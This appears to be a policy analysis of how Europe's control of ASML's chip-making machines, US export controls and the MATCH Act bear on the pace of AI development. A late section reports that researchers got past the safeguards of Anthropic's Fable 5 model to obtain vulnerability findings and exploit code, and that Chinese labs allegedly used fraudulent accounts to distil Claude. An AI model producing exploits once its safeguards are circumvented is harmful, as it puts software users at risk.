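ASML may be able to reduce computing power much faster than a halt in exports would, by switching off its EUV machines remotely. Evertiq's *ASML*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company told the Dutch government it could do this if China invaded Taiwan. Disabling TSMC's machines to slow AI would immediately stop most leading-edge chip production, including chips for phones and hospitals. Export law restricts what ASML may send abroad, but it does not clearly let a minister order ASML to disable a customer's machine. TSMC could prepare for such an order by disconnecting its machines from outside networks, if they can run that way.

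### How long a substitute for EUV would take

A long halt would encourage other companies to develop their own machines, but these probably wouldn't be ready in the first few years. Patel says ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production. At that pace, a rival with a working prototype at the end of 2026 would reach mass production between 2031 and 2033.

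Nanoimprint is further along as a product, since Canon already makes the machines, but none of the forecasts cited here gives a date by which the stamps will last long enough to make leading-edge chips. The American start-up Substrate is working on X-ray lithography and, according to Thompson's *ASML*, wants to build its own foundry in the United States. It would have to develop a new machine and a new manufacturing process together. Existing chipmakers could not simply replace an EUV machine with an X-ray one, because they would need different masks and have to adapt other manufacturing steps.

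China has been working on the problem for longer and has more engineers on it. Patel expects it to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many, and to be making perhaps 100 DUV machines a year, a figure Patel calls a shot in the dark. A Chinese commentator cited by Asia Times thinks China may need until about 2030 to build a DUV machine that can make 14-nanometre chips. China's current attempt depends on Zeiss lenses and Cymer light sources. Chinese machines would help Chinese chipmakers first, and American labs might not be allowed to use the chips.

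Even a manufacturer that could copy an EUV machine perfectly would need time to build many of them. ASML made 48 in 2025, after years of mass production and with thousands of suppliers. A new manufacturer that made 20 a year would need 15 years to match the 300 already installed.

### Would other European inputs work faster?

Zeiss could stop supplying optics to ASML, but this would reduce deliveries more slowly than an export halt, because ASML could first finish the machines for which it already had mirrors. Once ASML used up its stock, it would also have no replacement mirrors for installed machines.

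European companies also make tools for producing masks. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company majority-owned by Intel, makes machines that write chip patterns onto masks with many electron beams. Zeiss makes equipment that checks EUV masks for defects. Halting exports of these tools would not stop production of existing chips, because the factories already have the masks. It could delay new designs if mask makers ran short of capacity, but mask makers could keep using their installed machines or buy from NuFlare, IMS's Japanese competitor.

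Cutting off chemicals would reduce chip production fastest. Chip factories use photoresist every day and would have to stop once their stocks ran out, perhaps within months. But Japan dominates the supply of advanced photoresist, so among European inputs, withholding service and parts for EUV machines would have the quickest large effect.

### Could the EU hold AI development hostage?

Yglesias (2022) suggested in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* that ASML might give governments a way to regulate AI research when they seemed to have no other. Some people on AI forums go further and argue that the EU could stop exports from ASML and Zeiss, which would halt AI progress, if not immediately then inevitably over time.

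The supply chain is as fragile as this argument assumes, but the conclusion goes too far. If deliveries of new machines stopped but servicing continued, the stock of AI computing power would still grow about sixfold in three years. Losing service could eventually end most production of leading-edge chips, but the labs would keep the chips they had and could still improve their algorithms. They also have enough new computing capacity on the way to get through the first year. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027. If they added 14 gigawatts between them that year, making the chips would take about 50 machines, a sixth of those already installed.

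A threat to halt exports would also be weaker if the other side could wait. A government would have to halt deliveries for nearly two years before the labs fell two months behind, while ASML would lose sales from the first week. A threat to stop servicing machines would be stronger, because TSMC might lose production within months, but carrying it out would hurt every industry that uses advanced chips.

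Timing matters even more if AI is about to take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, a halt in exports of new machines from January 2027 would come too late to delay the arrival of such AI. The loss of service might deprive the labs of a few months of growth in computing power by the end of the year, and would hold them back more afterwards, when their automated researchers needed chips for experiments.

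If automation took until the end of 2030, a halt in machine exports might delay the necessary computing power by 9 to 13 months. Chipmakers could shorten that delay by shifting production from phone and computer chips to AI chips. The later automation came, the longer the delay would be, but China would also be more likely to have its own EUV machines by then.

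## How could the United States respond?

Some US laws apply to ASML's machines even though ASML makes them in the Netherlands, and the United States has used those laws, or threatened to use them, to keep the machines out of China. The laws would be less useful against a European halt in exports, because they can block deliveries but not compel ASML to make them. The United States would probably have to pressure Europe in other ways, such as tariffs, limits on cloud services or cuts in military support.

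### What ASML needs from America

ASML cannot build an EUV machine without parts from the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds half of the light source in San Diego, and a complete source has more than 450,000 components, according to Dylan. Another subsidiary, HMI in San Jose, develops electron-beam tools that find tiny defects on wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut. ASML owns all three operations, but they must obey American export rules because they are in the United States.

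ASML also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories did much of the early research. The licence probably gives Washington less power than it once did, because US patents usually expire 20 years after the application, and those from the 1990s have expired. Unpublished know-how has no such time limit, but withholding light sources would hurt ASML much faster than using the licence would.

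ASML's machines contain many chips that American companies designed, or that other companies designed with American software. ASML could replace some of these chips, but it would struggle to find an advanced chip that doesn't depend on American technology.

Casteels notes that nearly all of ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, and that TSMC is the largest. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, although IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China's share at about a fifth.

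### How US law applies to a Dutch machine

Suppose ASML builds an older DUV immersion machine in the Netherlands and sells it to a Chinese foundry for $60 million. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export the machine, and it may also need an American one under either of two rules.

The de minimis rule concerns the American parts inside the machine. For most goods going to China, the United States claims jurisdiction if "controlled" American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the price. Content is controlled if it would need a US licence to go to China on its own. If the machine contained $9 million of such parts, their share would be:

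9 ÷ 60 = 15 per cent

ASML would not need a US licence on this basis. But in October 2023 the United States lowered the threshold to zero for some DUV immersion machines if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough to require a licence. The rule made an exception for machines from a country that had put the same equipment on its own control list.

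ASML could in theory avoid the de minimis rule by replacing every controlled American part. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is harder to avoid, because it concerns the technology used to make the machine. It can apply if ASML made the machine directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. Some versions also apply if the machine contains a chip made with American tools. Almost every chip factory uses such tools, so a machine with any electronics could fall under the rule.

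If either rule applies, ASML has to ask the US Department of Commerce for a licence, which the department can refuse. A company that ignores the FDPR risks fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of access to American technology, as ChinaTalk explains. Foreign companies take these penalties seriously. In 2020 the United States used the FDPR against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips within months.

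Both rules depend on where the machine is going and who will use it. The current rules mainly concern China, and a sale to TSMC in Taiwan does not need US permission. The United States could write new rules for other destinations, but it has no reason to block machines that will print chips for Nvidia.

### How Washington got the Dutch to restrict sales to China

The Dutch first restricted ASML in 2019, when they stopped it from sending EUV machines to China. According to Casteels, the decision followed a White House visit by Mark Rutte, then prime minister.

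In October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of American chip-making equipment and then asked its allies to adopt similar rules. The Dutch had long complained that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese chipmakers manage without EUV. The rules restricted American companies before the Dutch had agreed to anything, and Dylan reports that Lam Research, which makes etching tools, suffered most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, called the move a "down payment".

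President Biden raised DUV immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. The Dutch rule followed in June and covered ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models.

But the Dutch government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping those models to China until January 2024. According to reports that Dylan cites, ASML sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. US officials were angry when they found out. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the models.

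The zero threshold of October 2023 brought two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under US law. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the same machines to its own control list, which met the condition for the American exception. Decisions about these exports then returned to the Dutch government, but it had now adopted the restriction the US government wanted.

In December 2024 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chip-making equipment. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but the rule covered ASML machines re-exported to China from certain other countries.

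The Dutch took eight months to follow the American rules of 2022, and 11 months to follow those of 2023.

### What former officials said about Dutch influence

*Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks. The interviews supported the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted DUV machines when it did.

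The interviewees did credit the Dutch with some influence, citing a small group of capable officials, close cooperation between the government and ASML, and Rutte's personal attention. The October 2023 rule even helped the Dutch in one respect, because they could tell China that the Americans had forced them.

Dylan nonetheless concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage. Washington would not have restricted its own companies in 2022 unless it had expected the controls to work. The apparent Dutch delay in 2023 mostly reflected a timetable that both sides had agreed in January. The Americans could have used the FDPR from the start, and one of them described it as a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official cited Dutch retaliation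 as a reason for restraint.

Dylan doesn't say how many people took part, so "no official" could mean three people or thirty. Former officials may also be reluctant to admit that a small ally limited their choices. The Americans in the study had worked for a president who wanted good relations with allies, so their answers are a poor guide to how restrained a different administration would be.

More important, the Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from TSMC or Intel. The interviews show that American officials did not fear such a threat, but are weaker evidence of how Washington would have reacted to one.

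### The MATCH Act

Congress is now close to replacing this kind of negotiation with a deadline. In April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten other members of the House introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its original text would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chip-making equipment for China and a few other countries. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

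To comply, the Netherlands would have to block exports of all DUV immersion machines to China, even the least precise. It would also have to stop ASML from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, including through remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. If the Netherlands did not comply, the US government would have to impose these controls itself, using a zero de minimis threshold and the FDPR. It could also let ASML have essential American components only if the finished machines did not go to China.

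Washington could lift its controls once the Dutch had adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had materially weakened theirs. The Dutch could therefore choose only whether Dutch or American law restricted ASML. The original bill would expire after five years.

Support for the MATCH Act grew after allegations that a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it in early December, which cleared the way for lawmakers to add it to the annual defence bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). As late as 8 December, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, suggested that the Act might have to wait until 2027. The negotiated text of the defence bill, released later that day, included it.

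The new version is softer, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December, the House could vote that week, and Congress seemed likely to pass the bill within days. If the president signed it on 20 December and the original deadlines still applied, the Dutch would have until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension.

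The Dutch government opposes the US bill to curb ASML's exports. In November its foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely ill-advised", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against it.

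The research firm Morningstar thought the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but that ASML could make up most of that by selling to other buyers, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ASML could not do the same with its service contracts. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. On 2025 sales, that would be nearly €5 billion a year. China might also retaliate, and ASML could face legal claims there under rules against complying with foreign sanctions.

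### How the EU could fight back

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video and heard the complaint from several ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He also offered closer coordination with Washington and announced no countermeasures.

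The EU's strongest countermeasure would be the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act seems to qualify, because it would threaten ASML's trade unless the Netherlands changed its export rules. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on exports.

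It would take about six months, though, while the MATCH Act would give the Dutch five. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. The EU also has to seek talks before it acts. The member states' decision needs the votes of 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it are six states with about 45 per cent of the population, so they would need nine more governments.

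The EU's general export permit prevents the Netherlands from blocking exports of chip-making machines to the United States on its own. The EU could restrict these exports under its Anti-Coercion Instrument if the United States coerced it. However, it could do so only to end the coercion, not to slow AI, and would have to lift the restrictions once Washington gave way.

The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the laws the statute covers. ASML would then have to break either European or American law, and experience suggests that companies in this position follow American law. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran despite the statute.

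The Dutch government still seems to prefer cooperation. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Its declaration is not legally binding and would not prevent a Dutch export halt, but withholding machines from TSMC would be the kind of disruption the group exists to prevent. Membership has not protected the Netherlands from the MATCH Act.

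### Is ASML a source of European power?

The Europe 2031 scenario treats ASML as one of Europe's few remaining sources of strategic leverage. In Casteels's summary, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. They call this sovereignty through indispensability.

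Casteels accepts that the United States needs ASML but thinks the Netherlands needs the United States more, because the Dutch have few alternatives to American customers, components and rules. Washington can also use the FDPR without Dutch consent, and the Dutch have no equivalent. Casteels gives an example from July 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring. The Hague sent a trade delegation to lobby against the MATCH Act but did not put any pressure on Washington over the accusation.

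The talks over China mostly support Casteels. The Dutch won some time and persuaded the Americans to restrict their own companies too, but the United States got nearly every restriction it asked for. The MATCH Act would reduce Dutch influence further, because US officials could no longer wait indefinitely for the Dutch government to agree.

A Dutch threat to stop supplying the makers of American AI chips may not be as weak as the Dutch position in the talks over China. In those talks, the Dutch could only refuse to join a restriction that Washington could impose without them. If the Dutch withheld machines from TSMC, Washington could not supply the machines itself. In that case, Dylan expects "mutually assured destruction at best", because the Netherlands could seriously hurt the United States only by sacrificing ASML's business.

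Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if:

- it controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace
- losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power
- the middle power can withstand retaliation, at least for a while

ASML meets the first condition, because no other company is likely to mass-produce EUV machines for years. Whether it meets the other two depends on how the United States would retaliate and who would suffer first.

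### What the United States could do to Europe

If the United States made the most obvious response and stopped sending Cymer's light sources to ASML in Veldhoven, ASML could not build the EUV machines that the United States wanted. A Dutch halt on exports to Taiwan and South Korea would become a worldwide halt, and Intel, Micron and TSMC's factory in Arizona would get no new machines either.

The United States could make better use of its control over ASML's American sites. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies in the United States to put certain orders first. The government could try to use the act to make Cymer send spare parts to chip factories instead of to Veldhoven, which might keep some machines running if ASML stopped servicing them. The United States could not produce a new EUV machine, because the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany.

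Most of the other replies would hurt parts of Europe that have nothing to do with chip-making.

| US reply | Precedent | What Europe would lose | Cost to the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict AI chip exports | A January 2025 rule would have capped sales to 17 EU states; the US withdrew it in May | New computing capacity | Nvidia's European sales |
| Suspend cloud services | US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Services that many companies and governments use every day | European customers, perhaps for good |
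| Cut off the strongest AI models | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | Access to those models | Some of the labs' revenue |
| Raise tariffs | The 15 per cent tariff that the EU accepted in July 2025 | Exports to the US | Higher prices for American buyers |
| Reduce military support | The pause in aid and intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Help for Ukraine, and parts and software for American weapons | Arms sales and influence in NATO |

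Suspending cloud services would be the most disruptive response. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the European market, and moving a large organisation to another provider can take years. The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague, showed the risk on a small scale. AP reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A general suspension would do far more damage, but it would also push governments around the world to look for other suppliers. Washington would more likely target a few Dutch ministries or companies.

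Cutting Europe off from American AI models would deprive the labs of European revenue, which a European government that wanted to slow them might have tried to do anyway. Halting shipments of light sources would also serve that government's aim, because it would further reduce the supply of chip-making machines. Tariffs and military pressure do not have this drawback for Washington.

New tariffs could take longer to impose than they used to. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose them, so new ones would need another legal basis and, in many cases, an investigation first. But even the threat of tariffs can win concessions, as it did in 2025, when the EU accepted a 15 per cent tariff while the United States was threatening 30 per cent.

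Military pressure may be the hardest for the Netherlands to withstand. The Dutch air force's only type of fighter jet is now the F-35, which needs American parts and software. In March 2025, Washington abruptly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, then resumed about a week later after Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire proposal.

The United States might also retaliate against milder measures, such as a fine under the AI Act. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December 2025 the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI, that could face restrictions in response to EU digital rules. That month the United States also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen some of those rules, from entering the country. The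 United States would probably respond to an AI Act fine with measures like these rather than by suspending cloud services. It would probably respond much more harshly if Europe shut American labs out of its market.

Britain would face similar pressure if it capped Google DeepMind's compute. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly because of British rules on digital services and food.

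### Who would suffer first?

ASML would start losing sales immediately. Excluding service and upgrades, its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €8.4 billion, or €2.8 billion a month, and almost none of that came from Europe. If a halt covered every destination outside the EU, ASML would lose as much in sales within two to two and a half months as Morningstar thought the MATCH Act could threaten in China. Its suppliers, including Zeiss and Trumpf, would soon lose orders too.

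Some of these sales would only be delayed. Chipmakers have nowhere else to buy EUV machines, so if the halt ended after a few months, most would still want theirs. ASML could keep building machines during the halt, but it would have to pay suppliers and staff with little money coming in from customers. The longer the halt lasted, the more customers would doubt whether they could rely on a European supplier.

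The United States would lose very little chip production in the first months, because chipmakers would still have their existing machines. American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research might lose orders sooner, since new etching tools are of little use on a production line without lithography machines. The largest immediate loss would probably be on the stock market. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that the supply of chips will keep growing, and a halt would give them a reason to doubt it. Within days, AI companies could find it harder to borrow.

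If ASML also stopped servicing machines in Taiwan and South Korea, the United States would have a much stronger reason to settle. It would also have a stronger reason to retaliate, as would every other country that needed the chips, including most of Europe.

If service continued, the Netherlands would have to hold out for nearly two years before the labs felt much effect. It gave way after seven weeks in its dispute with China over Nexperia.

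## How much can US export controls slow AI development?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that China can buy and the machines it can use to make its own. The results are the best available evidence of how a hardware shortage affects AI labs. Chinese labs have less computing power than they want, but they have stayed within about a year of American labs. By a rough calculation, the controls account for two to seven months of that gap.

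### Four years of changing rules

The first rules covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The US Commerce Department scores arithmetic by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's A100, this gives:

312 × 16 = 4,992

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing performance and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left the processing speed alone, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department dropped the connection test and added one for performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 on the processing measure, less than a sixth of an H100's score. This makes the H20 weak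 for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is good at running finished models.

Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the rules up to September 2025. Since then they have changed several more times.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | US restricts top AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | US extends the limits to the A800 and H800 |
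| December 2024 | US adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and 140 Chinese entities |
| January to May 2025 | US announces worldwide limits on AI chip exports, then withdraws them |
| April to August 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20, then grants it for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| September 2025 | Beijing bars its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips |
| January 2026 | US eases licences for the H200, with a 25 per cent tariff |
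| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips to China |

The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the rule that allowed its sale to China. Beijing then became the obstacle to sales. Tom's Hardware reported that by May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none of the chips had arrived, and that President Trump said China wanted to develop its own.

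Some sales evidently went ahead later. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in its latest quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. A lab that had all of them could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt to shipments of US-approved AI chips to China on 17 November, a day after Washington issued new export rules. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

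China can also get the United States to loosen its export controls. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

### Chinese chips without EUV

Chinese foundries can make AI chips with DUV machines, but many of the chips are defective. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's newest Ascend AI processors worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. A wafer has room for about 80 processors of this size, so the number of working processors per wafer rose from about 16 to about 32.

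Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 chips of one model in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. Even the higher figure for 2025, around 300,000, is not far above the 200,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had already installed at a single site in Memphis.

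CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors that reached Huawei through intermediaries, despite the US rules. Some of Huawei's apparent success without EUV therefore came from chips made in Taiwan rather than from Chinese manufacturing.

Memory may hold China back more than processors do. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service see high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint for Huawei, and China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax controls on it. Yet as of September 2025, Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make this memory, was not on the US list of restricted companies and could still buy American equipment. The list names particular companies, so others can sometimes buy for them. In September 2025, the United States accused several Chinese firms of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC, China's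 largest chip foundry.

### What the labs say they lack

Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters in early 2025 found that China had 15 per cent of their computing power and the United States had 75 per cent. The Europe 2031 project quotes shares of 11 per cent for China and 87 per cent for the United States in 2026, but these measure something different, so they don't show that China's share fell.

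Chinese developers have been open about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because DeepSeek had used less training compute. Tencent told investors in autumn 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips.

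Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to the next generation of models. Other labs short of chips could in principle ration customers' use to protect their research. If they behave like Alibaba instead, a chip shortage would slow research sooner than one would expect from the computing power needed for training runs alone.

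The measured capability gap between American and Chinese models is still fairly small. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, June 2026) describes open models, the best of which are Chinese, as "only months behind". Benchmarks may understate the gap, though, because a lab can train for a well-known test more easily than for unfamiliar work.

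### Ways round a hardware limit

Chinese labs have obtained restricted chips through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of supply.

Renting chips is easier and usually legal. A Chinese company can, for example, pay for time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The worldwide limits that Washington withdrew in May 2025 would have restricted such rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote use. *A Kill Switch for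 Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a lab benefit from computing power that another developer has already used. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

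If each of these exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, together they came to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That is too little to replace ordinary training, but the exchanges are valuable in the later stages of training, where good examples of reasoning or programming can save a lab many failed experiments. Because distillation requires a better model to copy, it helps a lab catch up much more than get ahead.

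Efficiency has helped too, although perhaps less than the excitement over DeepSeek suggested. V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, its main training run took:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek did this on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rules. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, six times as much. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and was somewhat weaker. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest rate in Barnett's range, they improve 6.8-fold in 21 months, so DeepSeek was roughly on trend. It also published its methods, which American labs could apply to far more chips.

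The controls have encouraged Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's chips, but they have not fully done so. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia's. *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, an article on the cryptocurrency site Blockport, says that by April 2026 DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's processors for both training and use. Tencent and Alibaba expected the supply of Chinese chips to rise through 2026. Beijing had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in chips by 2030, so it would probably have subsidised the industry anyway, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

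### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

Chinese labs trailed American ones before the controls began, and they also have less money. Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, according to Shamir, while Alibaba announced a plan in early 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years. The controls may account for some of that spending gap, as Tencent's unspent budget suggests. Since September 2025, Beijing's own decisions have also caused some of China's chip shortage.

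One way to estimate the controls' share is to work out how far behind a country should be with less hardware. Suppose Chinese and American labs have equally good algorithms. If Americans have *r* times as much computing power, and effective compute (hardware multiplied by efficiency) grows *g*-fold a year, China's lag in years is:

ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The shares of the world's computing power are 87 and 11 per cent, so the ratio *r* is 7.9. Hardware grows about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, total growth *g* is about 10-fold a year and the lag is 11 months. If efficiency instead grows 60-fold a year, Barnett's highest estimate, the lag is just under five months. The observed average lag of seven months falls between these two figures.

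Nobody knows what share China would have had without the controls. The next table shows results for shares of 20 and 30 per cent, with the rest of the world's share held at 2 per cent.

| China's share without controls | Lag due to controls, if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Lag due to controls, if efficiency grows 60-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 30% | 7 months | 3 months |

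These estimates are only rough, because they use a country's total computing power to approximate what its best lab can use, and they leave out chips rented abroad. The controls have also had little time to work. Chinese labs could legally buy H800 chips until late 2023, and could keep training on them for years. If China's share of computing power keeps falling, the gap should widen.

Chinese labs have worked around these controls through smuggling, renting and distillation, which all rely on plentiful chips or better models elsewhere. If a European halt in exports of chipmaking machines caused a worldwide shortage, American labs would not have these options and would be left with better algorithms and whatever substitutes for EUV appeared. The Chinese experience therefore probably understates how much an equally severe worldwide shortage would slow frontier development.

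### The order that switched off Fable 5

The US government has more direct control over American labs than over Chinese ones, and it used that control in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

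Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the exploit.

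According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

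### Is using a chatbot an export?

The letter relied on a power that the Commerce Department often uses to stop sales of chips and equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a certain export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

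Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more doubtful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

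The larger difficulty is whether anything was exported. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A foreign employee of Anthropic who handles the model's weights probably receives the technology, but a customer sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights or source code. The department has previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

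The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the finished program. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export, so the possibility of extraction seems a weak argument. A more promising argument is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology, but the letter covered the models as a whole. Legion Legaltech, a small legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

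### How access returned

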